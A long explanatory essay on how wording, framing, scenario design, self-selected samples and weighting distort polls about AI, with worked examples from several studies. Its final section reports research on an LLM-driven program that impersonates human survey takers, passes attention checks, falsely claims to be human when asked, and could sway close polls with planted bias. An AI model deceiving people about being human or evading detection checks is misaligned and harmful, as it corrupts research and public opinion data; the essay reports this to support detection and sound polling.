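| Rethink Priorities | "Some" leaders in favour and others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

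Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support in their poll. They wrote that "some" leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and they added the opposing view of other technology leaders. But when YouGov added the letter's critics to its question, support fell by only one point.

Unlike YouGov, Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral option, and it found its respondents through a different website. YouGov's second group rated nine possible causes of human extinction before being asked about a pause, which may have made a pause more attractive.

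YouGov used identical words about the letter in both polls, yet support was 69% in the first and 61% a few days later. About 333 people saw that wording in the second poll, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It was also larger than the gap between different wordings within one poll, so a gap between separate polls is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

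YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but its experiment was too small to establish this. Support was four points higher in the version with the letter than in the version with no arguments, but the margin of error for that difference is about 7.5 points. Mentioning the letter could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it slightly.

Answers to other questions that year differed even more between polls. Elsey and Moss's survey for Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question in January 2023 and got 55%. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities survey. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may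 have brought hostile machines to mind. But it also offered fewer answer options and polled different people, so the two polls can't show how much of the 39-point gap came from that description.

### What a question makes people think of

Comparing answers from the same respondents avoids some of these problems. In YouGov's second poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone with the second concern should also have the first, so at least 23% of respondents either contradicted themselves or became concerned while answering. Naming a cause seems to have increased reported concern, as support theory predicts.

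A time limit can lower the share of respondents who say AI is likely to cause human extinction. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought this was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov set no time limit, and 44% called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of a very distant future.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In YouGov's polls, 46% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Elsey and Moss point out that this could mean people think extinction is likely, think it would be bad, or feel anxious about it. They instead asked how much people worry in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. A campaign group that wants to report public anxiety should ask the second kind of question, even though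 the result is less striking.

### Human-like words and alarming articles

Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tests whether such language changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave US participants on Prolific a survey, a packet of articles and then a second survey. They analysed responses from the 815 people who had passed a reading test.

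Each of the four main packets contained seven or eight pages from news articles, press releases and white papers. Two packets were about large language models and two were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each technology, one packet described the systems in human-like terms and the other gave the same facts without those terms. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

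The researchers compared the average change in answers between readers of the two versions, then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the language matters as they would be if it didn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect.

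With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI, who is responsible for its harms and whether its impact on society is positive. It was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, about teachers' competence compared with AI.

A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", showed that opinions could change in a single session. Its articles covered catastrophic risks and included a claim that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Its 97 readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

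There was moderate evidence that the articles did not change readers' views on the replacement of human workers. Although the articles were about catastrophe, the result for loss of human control was inconclusive.

The finding on safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, always in the same order. If the later questions were harder to answer positively, measured confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. Comparing two packets cancels out this problem, but the Doomsday result only compares one group's answers before and after reading.

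### News articles for and against AI

A larger US experiment from May 2024 compared the effects of good and bad news about AI. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article on how AI could harm the same areas. All groups read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. The table shows the changes relative to the control group on scales from 1 to 7.

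| Opinion | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve five areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | Not significant | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all problems before release | Not significant | +0.31 |

A change of 0.67 is about 11% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. On the campaign group's slider from 0 to 100, that would be 11 points. The article on risks had two to three times the effect of the article on benefits, and only the risk article changed views on regulation. It also slightly reduced trust in science to solve problems. (The published text gives identical effects for benefits outweighing risks and for support for development, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

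The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule didn't affect the control group, which had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks. If the groups were originally equal in size, the researchers lost at least a third of those assigned to an article. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which could explain part of the differences between the groups.

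The articles also covered nearly the same areas as the first set of questions. Someone who has just read that AI will harm education may repeat this when asked about education. The effects on general support for AI are better evidence that the articles influenced opinion, although the researchers also measured these immediately after people read the articles.

Shorter texts seem to influence opinion less than longer ones, though this comparison is between separate experiments with different questions. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers, along with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% without a sentence, 59% after the positive one and 55% after the negative one.

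Good news about AI can affect views on regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages increased optimism, lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled technology.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

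Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments from February to June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans.

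Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

On a scale from 1 to 5, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested.

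If the headlines distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | — | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | — | — | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | — | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
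| Impact, 1 to 10 | — | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The lower impact rating in the second experiment is the only result that points towards distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, it did not recur in the larger third experiment, and the only clearly significant change was in the opposite direction.

The researchers' original question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixed separate judgements. Someone could believe that AI will be capable of causing mass unemployment but that governments will prevent it. The researchers therefore split the question into three. Asking about likelihood and impact separately removes this ambiguity, so the likelihood and impact rows are the better test.

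Respondents could rate every risk as serious, but newspapers and parliaments have more limited attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review, therefore treats the result as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individual readers, but leaves open whether it affects funding and regulation. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines in one sitting, not to months of coverage.

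### Speeches by an imaginary politician

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) checked whether the effects of reading a text lasted. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. Each three-paragraph statement discussed the economic effects of automation and AI, and promised policies to match. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

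The table shows changes relative to the group that read nothing, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | Not significant |

Among respondents who read no statement first, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. Reading a pessimistic statement raised support for intervention to about 71%. It changed the reasons people gave more than it changed whether they wanted intervention.

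The balanced statement described possible gains and losses, yet it raised support for intervention by four points. A question with arguments from both sides may therefore get different answers from one with no arguments, because the two sides do not necessarily cancel out. Grace and Young suspected this when probabilities fell in the version of their AI Impacts poll that included counterarguments.

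All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies, possibly because each showed a politician promising to act. The statements could also make people less inclined to take part in politics. Stated willingness to sign a petition fell mainly among people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effect on work. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

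Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. They found no difference between the groups in support for intervention (p = 0.80) or for any specific policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, a comparison between two of them had a margin of error of roughly five points. The follow-up would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's original effect but could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. The US presidential election and the fall of the German government between the surveys may have made participants forget the statements.

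### What a text implies without stating it

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know how whole political statements affect readers, so it did not matter that each statement combined a forecast with a promise. Many scenario surveys instead change one feature of a future, such as the speed of AI progress, to learn what people think of that feature. This works only if readers' other assumptions about that future stay the same.

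In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if readers hold the same beliefs about its background whichever version they see. Random assignment cannot guarantee this. It makes the two groups alike, but each group then reads a different text and may fill in the missing details differently.

In their main example, a 2015 survey, the researchers told 3,080 Americans that a country developing nuclear weapons either was or was not a democracy, and asked whether they would support attacking it. The survey also included placebo questions, which ask about things the tested feature should not affect. These covered ten background features, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. To make sure the tested feature could not affect them, the researchers asked what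 the country had been like ten years earlier.

In the basic version, the groups answered all ten questions differently. People who read about a democracy pictured a richer country that was more likely to be majority Christian and allied with the United States. Any of these assumptions, rather than democracy itself, could therefore explain their lower support for an attack.

Readers who inferred that a democracy was richer were being sensible, since real democracies do tend to be richer. Dafoe and colleagues expect readers to update their beliefs about anything they think usually accompanies the stated feature. Researchers showed any awareness of this problem in only 14% of the scenario experiments that Dafoe and colleagues reviewed.

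### A worked example with rapid progress

Suppose the campaign group writes two versions of its 2040 scenario, identical except that AI progress has been rapid in one and slow in the other. It asks readers to rate how good each future would be, from 0 to 100. Readers of the rapid version are more likely to assume that many people have lost their jobs and that regulation was weak.

| Belief about the scenario | Share who hold it, rapid | Share who hold it, slow | Effect of the belief on the rating |
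|---|---|---|---|
| Many people have lost their jobs | 70% | 30% | −20 points |
| AI regulation was weak | 60% | 40% | −15 points |

Suppose also that rapid progress would raise the rating by 5 points if readers kept both beliefs the same. The group would then measure a difference of

5 + (0.70 − 0.30) × (−20) + (0.60 − 0.40) × (−15) = 5 − 8 − 3 = −6 points.

The group would report that people dislike rapid progress, although they like progress itself and dislike what they assume comes with it.

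Whether the group should remove both assumptions depends on its question. Job losses could be a real consequence of rapid progress, so a study of opinion on rapid progress as a whole should include them. Weak regulation is different, because it may have existed before the progress began and helped cause it. Holding only regulation equal gives 5 − 8 = −3 points, while holding both equal gives +5. Each of the three numbers is correct for a different question.

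A placebo question can reveal the problem with regulation. After the rating, the researchers could ask how strict the country's AI laws were in 2026, before the two futures diverged. The speed of later progress cannot have changed those laws, so the two groups of respondents should give the same answers if the versions are information equivalent. With 500 people per version, a gap of 20 percentage points would be more than six times its standard error of about three points. A question about jobs in 2040 would also be useful, but it would not be a placebo, because the speed of progress could affect jobs.

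The group can't correct for this afterwards without knowing how much a belief in weak regulation lowers a person's rating. People who assume weak regulation may also be more pessimistic in general, so comparing their ratings with other people's could exaggerate the effect.

### Stating the facts, or leaving them to chance

The simplest remedy is to state the same background in both versions. The group could write that, since 2030, every large AI model has needed approval from an independent agency. If this reduced the gap in beliefs about regulation from 20 points to 4, the resulting error would fall from 3 points to 0.6.

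In the experiment on democracies, stated facts about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but rarely eliminated them. The facts did little to reduce differences on region, religion or wealth. In the AI scenario, readers given a sentence about regulation might still assume that a few companies keep all the profits.

Stating one fact can also lead readers to assume others. If readers are told that progress was rapid and employment stayed high, they may conclude that the country has strong unions or a generous government. They would then be rating an unusually well-run country in one version and an ordinary one in the other. Adding facts to prevent this makes the scenario longer and eventually hard to believe, a problem shared by scenarios that combine many features at random.

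Telling readers to treat the scenario as general, not as a real case in the news, did not help. Dafoe and colleagues got the best results by having chance decide, within the story, whether the country stayed a democracy. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president dies and the army takes over, or the president survives and the country remains a democracy. Since the bullet's path has nothing to do with the country's religion or wealth, readers of the two versions have little reason to imagine different countries. The differences on most placebo questions became much smaller. Support for an attack was still lower when the country was a democracy, so the original conclusion still held.

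The campaign group could write that companies in a country with strict AI laws all tried a new training method in 2030, and that the method either worked or failed for technical reasons nobody could have predicted. Readers would then have less reason to connect rapid progress with weak laws.

This method also has limits. The results apply to progress that comes from a lucky discovery, and people may feel differently about progress that companies achieve by cutting corners. Respondents can also draw other conclusions from the lucky discovery. In another experiment, a company allocated free childcare places by lottery and told people whether they had won. Winners and losers still differed somewhat in their background beliefs, perhaps because winners assumed the company offered many places and losers assumed it offered few. An AI version would need its own placebo questions to check for such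 differences.

### Which texts change answers

The experiments suggest that what a text claims about AI matters more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Adding claims about risks or benefits usually had a detectable effect, but removing the human terms while keeping the facts did not.

| Change in the text | Immediate effect |
|---|---|
| Human-like language in long articles | None detected |
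| Five headlines about existential risk | +6% to +7% of the scale for AI's capability to cause it |
| Article on benefits | +4% to +7% of the scale for views of AI |
| Article on risks | −11% to −13% of the scale for views of AI |
| Optimistic political statement | −2.6 points in the share wanting intervention |
| Pessimistic political statement | +6.7 points in the share wanting intervention |

The rows use different units, so they can't be ranked exactly. In the experiment with news articles, bad news had a larger effect than good news on every opinion measured. The pessimistic political statement also changed support for intervention more than the optimistic one did. But the optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign a petition by three points, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect on it. The article on risks changed general views of AI about three times as much as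 it changed support for regulation (0.67 points against 0.21), so a pollster can't assume that a text that makes people more negative about AI will increase support for a particular policy by the same amount.

Only Battiston and colleagues looked for the effects again later, and they no longer found any. Even a temporary effect is a serious problem for a poll, because respondents answer while the text is fresh in their minds. The campaign group's best course is to ask for the rating before visitors see its paragraph on layoffs. To measure the paragraph's effect, it can run a split-ballot experiment and publish both averages with the full text.

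## Who answers: volunteers, paid panels and simulated respondents

The campaign group could correct its wording, slider and scenario and still publish the wrong number, because the 3,000 people who answered may hold different views from the people who didn't. The size of this error depends on how strongly a person's opinion affects their chance of answering.

Give each person an opinion y, which is 1 if they favour a pause in AI development and 0 if they don't, and a probability r of answering the survey. The survey's average then differs from the public's by about

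bias = Cov(r, y) / r̄,

where r̄ is the average response rate and Cov(r, y) is the covariance between responding and opinion. The covariance is positive if people who favour a pause are more likely to answer, and zero if opinion makes no difference.

Suppose 40% of the public favour a pause, and 2% of supporters answer a survey compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, 800 supporters and 300 others reply, so 800/1,100 = 73% of respondents are in favour. The formula gives the same result. The average response rate is 1.1% and the covariance is 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0036, so the bias is 0.0036/0.011 = 0.33, or 33 percentage points.

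The formula does not include the number of respondents. If the survey reaches ten million people, it collects 110,000 answers and the result is still 73%, but the margin of error shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.26, so the wrong answer looks more certain. A random sample of two or three people would typically get about as close to the truth as those 110,000 answers.

Higher response rates don't help by themselves either. If 40% of supporters and 10% of everyone else answered, the survey would again find 73% support, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. The odds of support in the survey equal the odds in the public multiplied by that ratio. A pollster rarely knows the ratio but can show what different guesses imply. A finding of 73% means that 57% of the public favour a pause if supporters were twice as likely to answer, and 40% if they were four times as likely.

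### Readers of a book and members of a forum

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute ran a survey alongside *Life 3.0*, a book about AI by the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people. The institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) says the survey "drew over 50,000 people" that year, which may include people who opened it without finishing.

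The published results first show when, if ever, respondents expect AI to outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether they think that would be good. The next results cover whether respondents want superintelligence, what sort of future they want, who should be in control, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. A final question offers 12 futures from the book. The institute charted the preferences and updated the charts as more people answered.

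*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each future in a line or two. The futures include a "Benevolent Dictator" AI that most people are glad to obey, a "Protector God" that helps people while hiding from them, and a "Zookeeper" that keeps a few unhappy humans. Similar futures split the vote, and with 12 options one could come first with less than 10% of it.

The list also gave opponents of superintelligence no option of a democracy that bans it and otherwise carries on. In the summaries, humans themselves halt progress towards superintelligence in only two futures, a surveillance state called "1984" and a return to an Amish style of life. In a third, humanity destroys itself before building it. A low vote for these three futures would therefore be weak evidence about how many people support a ban.

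The Future of Life Institute asked about policy more directly in a national poll of 2,000 US adults, which it reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is safe, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% backed the status quo.

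For the 2017 survey, the institute looked for respondents among its own readers. In *August, 2017 Newsletter*, Kumar (2017) told subscribers that "we need to include as many voices as possible" and linked to the survey. Respondents therefore selected themselves twice, first by following the institute or the book and then by deciding to answer. Nearly a million people visited the institute's website in 2017, so even 50,000 respondents would be equal to about one in twenty visitors. The results page also carried an invitation to take part, so later respondents could see what earlier ones had chosen.

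A much smaller poll ran in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. In the LessWrong version of *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, the organiser posted about 30 positions as comments, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building human-level AI, and readers voted to agree or disagree with each. After three days, a global pause had the strongest support, while a pause by one country had almost none, and voters strongly opposed never building human-level AI. They mostly thought it acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in it.

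The organiser concluded that rationalists seem to prefer a global pause "either now or soon", but warned that only about 30 people had voted. Even a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 points, and these voters had chosen to open a post about slowing AI down. They could also skip positions, so the results for different positions may come from different people. If "near zero" support refers to agreements minus disagreements, it could mean either that few people voted or that similar numbers agreed and disagreed.

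The poll can still refute sweeping claims. Some critics had said that rationalists want to speed up AI so they can live forever, and others had said that rationalists want no human-level AI at all. A few dozen votes can show that neither claim is true of all rationalists, but they can't show how common each view is.

Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, another volunteer survey, states that it is not an opinion poll. Such a label is easy to add, and journalists who read it will know not to quote the percentages as public opinion.

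### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of a volunteer audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions followed. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

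The main question asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the typical change, because the middle ranges are 20 points wide and a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

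| How much people had heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Newcomers' views moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from just two people. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

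Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the arguments. Careless answering would produce about as many falls as rises, and there were 29 rises and six falls. But people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Spending an hour thinking about extinction might also have raised estimates, whatever anyone said. Also, 40 people who answered the first survey have no matching second one. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured rise is too large.

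A lottery for seats would have created a control group, with the losers answering both surveys at home. Alternatively, the organisers could have surveyed a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it, so that nobody had an earlier answer to compare with. Politeness towards the speaker would still affect the answers, but a follow-up survey some weeks later would reduce this effect and show whether the change lasted. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effects of a politician's statement had disappeared after two months.

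The audience differed from the public before the talk. The survey asked, in wording other pollsters had already used, whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

| Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| 1,001 US voters in a YouGov poll, July 2023 | 70% |
| 89 people at the event, before the talk | 93% |
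| The same 89, after the talk | 96% |

If the audience came from a population like YouGov's, people who agreed would have to be almost six times as likely to attend and answer as people who didn't. Some of the gap could be a real change in opinion, since AI advanced a great deal between 2023 and 2026. Even so, the 23-point gap between the voters and the audience was much larger than the three points the talk itself added.

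### Inviting people at random

A probability sample removes the first step of self-selection because the researcher picks whom to invite, but people can still refuse. In the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, about a quarter of those invited replied, and 41% of the respondents expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment. If people who expected this were 1.3 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true figure would be about 35%. That error is noticeable but much smaller than a ratio of four or six would cause, and a large ratio is less likely when the researchers choose whom to contact.

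Random recruitment also reaches people who would never visit a website about AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research methodologies* (2024) describes a US survey on KnowledgePanel, whose members the polling firm Ipsos recruits at random. Among respondents, 32% had heard or read a lot about AI, 59% a little and 9% nothing. When the center asked how AI would affect daily life, 23% said they didn't know. The campaign group's visitors probably include few such people.

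Paid opt-in panels fall between newsletter volunteers and a random sample in how representative they are. Members join for money and often accept a survey before they know its subject, so their opinion of AI has less effect on whether they answer. But people who fill in surveys for pay may differ from the general population in other ways, such as how much time they spend online.

### What weighting can repair

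Pollsters who use paid panels usually weight the answers. Each respondent counts in proportion to

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

Suppose half the adults in a country have a degree, but 80% of a survey's respondents do. Graduates get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and everyone else gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others favour a pause, the unweighted result is 56% and the weighted result is 50%. Pollsters often also weight by age, sex and political party. Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix B* prints weighted and unweighted percentages side by side, so readers can see how much weighting changed each answer.

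The correction works if the graduates who answered have the same opinions, on average, as those who didn't. In the opening example, supporters of a pause were four times as likely to answer as other people. Suppose that ratio and the 40% support are the same in every group defined by age, sex and education. Measured support is then 73% in each group, so the weighted average is also 73%, whatever weights are used.

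The usual weighting variables are also weak predictors of what people think about AI. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, tried to predict Americans' concern about AI from personal characteristics including sex, politics, religiosity and spirituality. Together, these characteristics explained 8% of the variation in concern, and only being a woman and being spiritual had clear, though small, effects. A sample could therefore match the country on all of them and still be far more worried about AI than the population as a whole.

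Weighting often misses knowledge of computers. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people with programming experience viewed the development of AI more favourably than others of the same age, sex, education and party (regression coefficient 0.30, *Appendix C*). A panel with too many programmers will therefore look too favourable to AI even after standard weighting.

Researchers could weight on interest in AI directly, but no census records it, so they would have to take a benchmark from a probability sample, such as the 32%, 59% and 9% above. Suppose that 80% of the campaign group's visitors have heard a lot about AI, 19% a little and 1% nothing. The three groups' weights would be 0.4, 3.1 and 9. With weights this uneven, the 3,000 visitors would give a result about as precise as one from 1,100 equally weighted visitors.

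This adjustment also relies heavily on the 30 visitors who have heard nothing about AI, since they must represent 9% of the country. They are unlikely to be typical of that 9%, because they came to a campaign website about AI without having heard of AI.

### Answers written by language models

A newer problem with paid panels is that some answers may not come from people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys. It receives an invented age, income, education and party, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

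A one-sentence instruction never to be negative about China reduced the share of trials in which the program named China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 answers biased in this way could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

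Those polls were vulnerable because the race was close. If 60% of 1,500 people oppose a policy, reversing the majority takes more than 300 fake supporters. Shifting the average by a few points takes fewer. If the 1,500 are evenly divided, 167 fake answers on one side would raise its share from 50% to 55%, which a campaign group might announce as a trend.

In a split-ballot experiment, a model that can infer what the researcher hopes to find may give answers that support it, which would make the framing effect look larger than it is among people. When Westwood gave the program a well-known experiment about military strikes on democracies and non-democracies, it identified the study's purpose in 85% of trials with one version and 96% with the other.

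*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing a program can complete a survey is much easier than showing it can stay in a panel without being removed. Companies such as Prolific track members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. The reply also distinguishes programs that answer unaided from people who use a chatbot to help them answer. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

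Prolific also funded a study of how often this happens, which Retraction Watch covered in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Old-fashioned scripts probably produced most of the flagged answers, because these were worse than human ones, while chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders could not test its tool.

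In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) independently compared 12 detection methods in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, testing them on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and wrongly flagged almost no people. These methods measured typing patterns, set tasks that are easy for a model but not for a person, or hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. They did not keep the method that tracked how respondents moved a slider.

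| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Each platform had 76 to 205 respondents, so the exact ranking is uncertain, and chance could explain the gap between Prolific and the people surveyed in person. Some respondents who failed the tests may be humans who looked up answers or pasted text. But an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance escaped detection every time. It cost $6.23 to run and earned $1, a loss that would deter a fraudster but not a government trying to sway a poll.

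The survey ended by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. MTurk's average was 2.33 with the flagged answers and 1.22 without them, while people surveyed in person averaged 0.86. Polls about AI are therefore especially vulnerable to bias, because the answers most likely to come from AI, or from people who rely on it, also tend to be more favourable to it. But deleting flagged answers removes genuine opinions if some of them come from real people who like chatbots.

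Respondents probably use AI for part of a survey more often than they automate the whole thing. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI for open-ended questions. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though copying alone doesn't prove that they used a chatbot. This is a bigger problem for researchers who collect written scenarios than for those who collect slider ratings, which is why Kieslich and colleagues disabled pasting.

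Human fraud is older and may still be the larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes networks of people who trade survey accounts and tips for passing the checks. He found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the money.

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) suggests using hard problems to catch models. When its researchers gave GPT-5 different social backgrounds, its attitudes varied with the background, but its performance on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, did not. Westwood's program, which was instructed to imitate human limitations, was harder to catch this way. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

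### Replacing respondents on purpose

Some researchers openly use models as respondents. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes "silicon sampling", in which researchers give a model the profile of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and record its answer as that person's. Repeating this with thousands of profiles produces a simulated poll for very little money.

Average answers from simulated respondents are often close to those from real people. The political scientist James Bisbee and his colleagues showed this in 2024 by having ChatGPT rate social and political groups as if it were various Americans, and comparing its ratings with those in the American National Election Studies. But ChatGPT's answers varied less than people's, and the relationships between personal traits and opinions often differed from those in the survey. The same instructions also produced different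 results three months later.

Westwood's data contain a small example of the same problem. He used his program to repeat an earlier political science experiment, with a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

| Answer | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Favour strongly | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| Favour somewhat | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| Neither | 22.8% | 0.7% |
| Oppose somewhat | 23.4% | 35.7% |
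| Oppose strongly | 14.9% | 7.0% |

On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 100 (strong support), the people average 50 and the program 57. A pollster might accept that error, but the program also gives almost no undecided answers, which would be a serious fault in a survey about AI's future, where many people have no settled view. Models can also exaggerate agreement and understate disagreement, according to earlier findings cited in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026).

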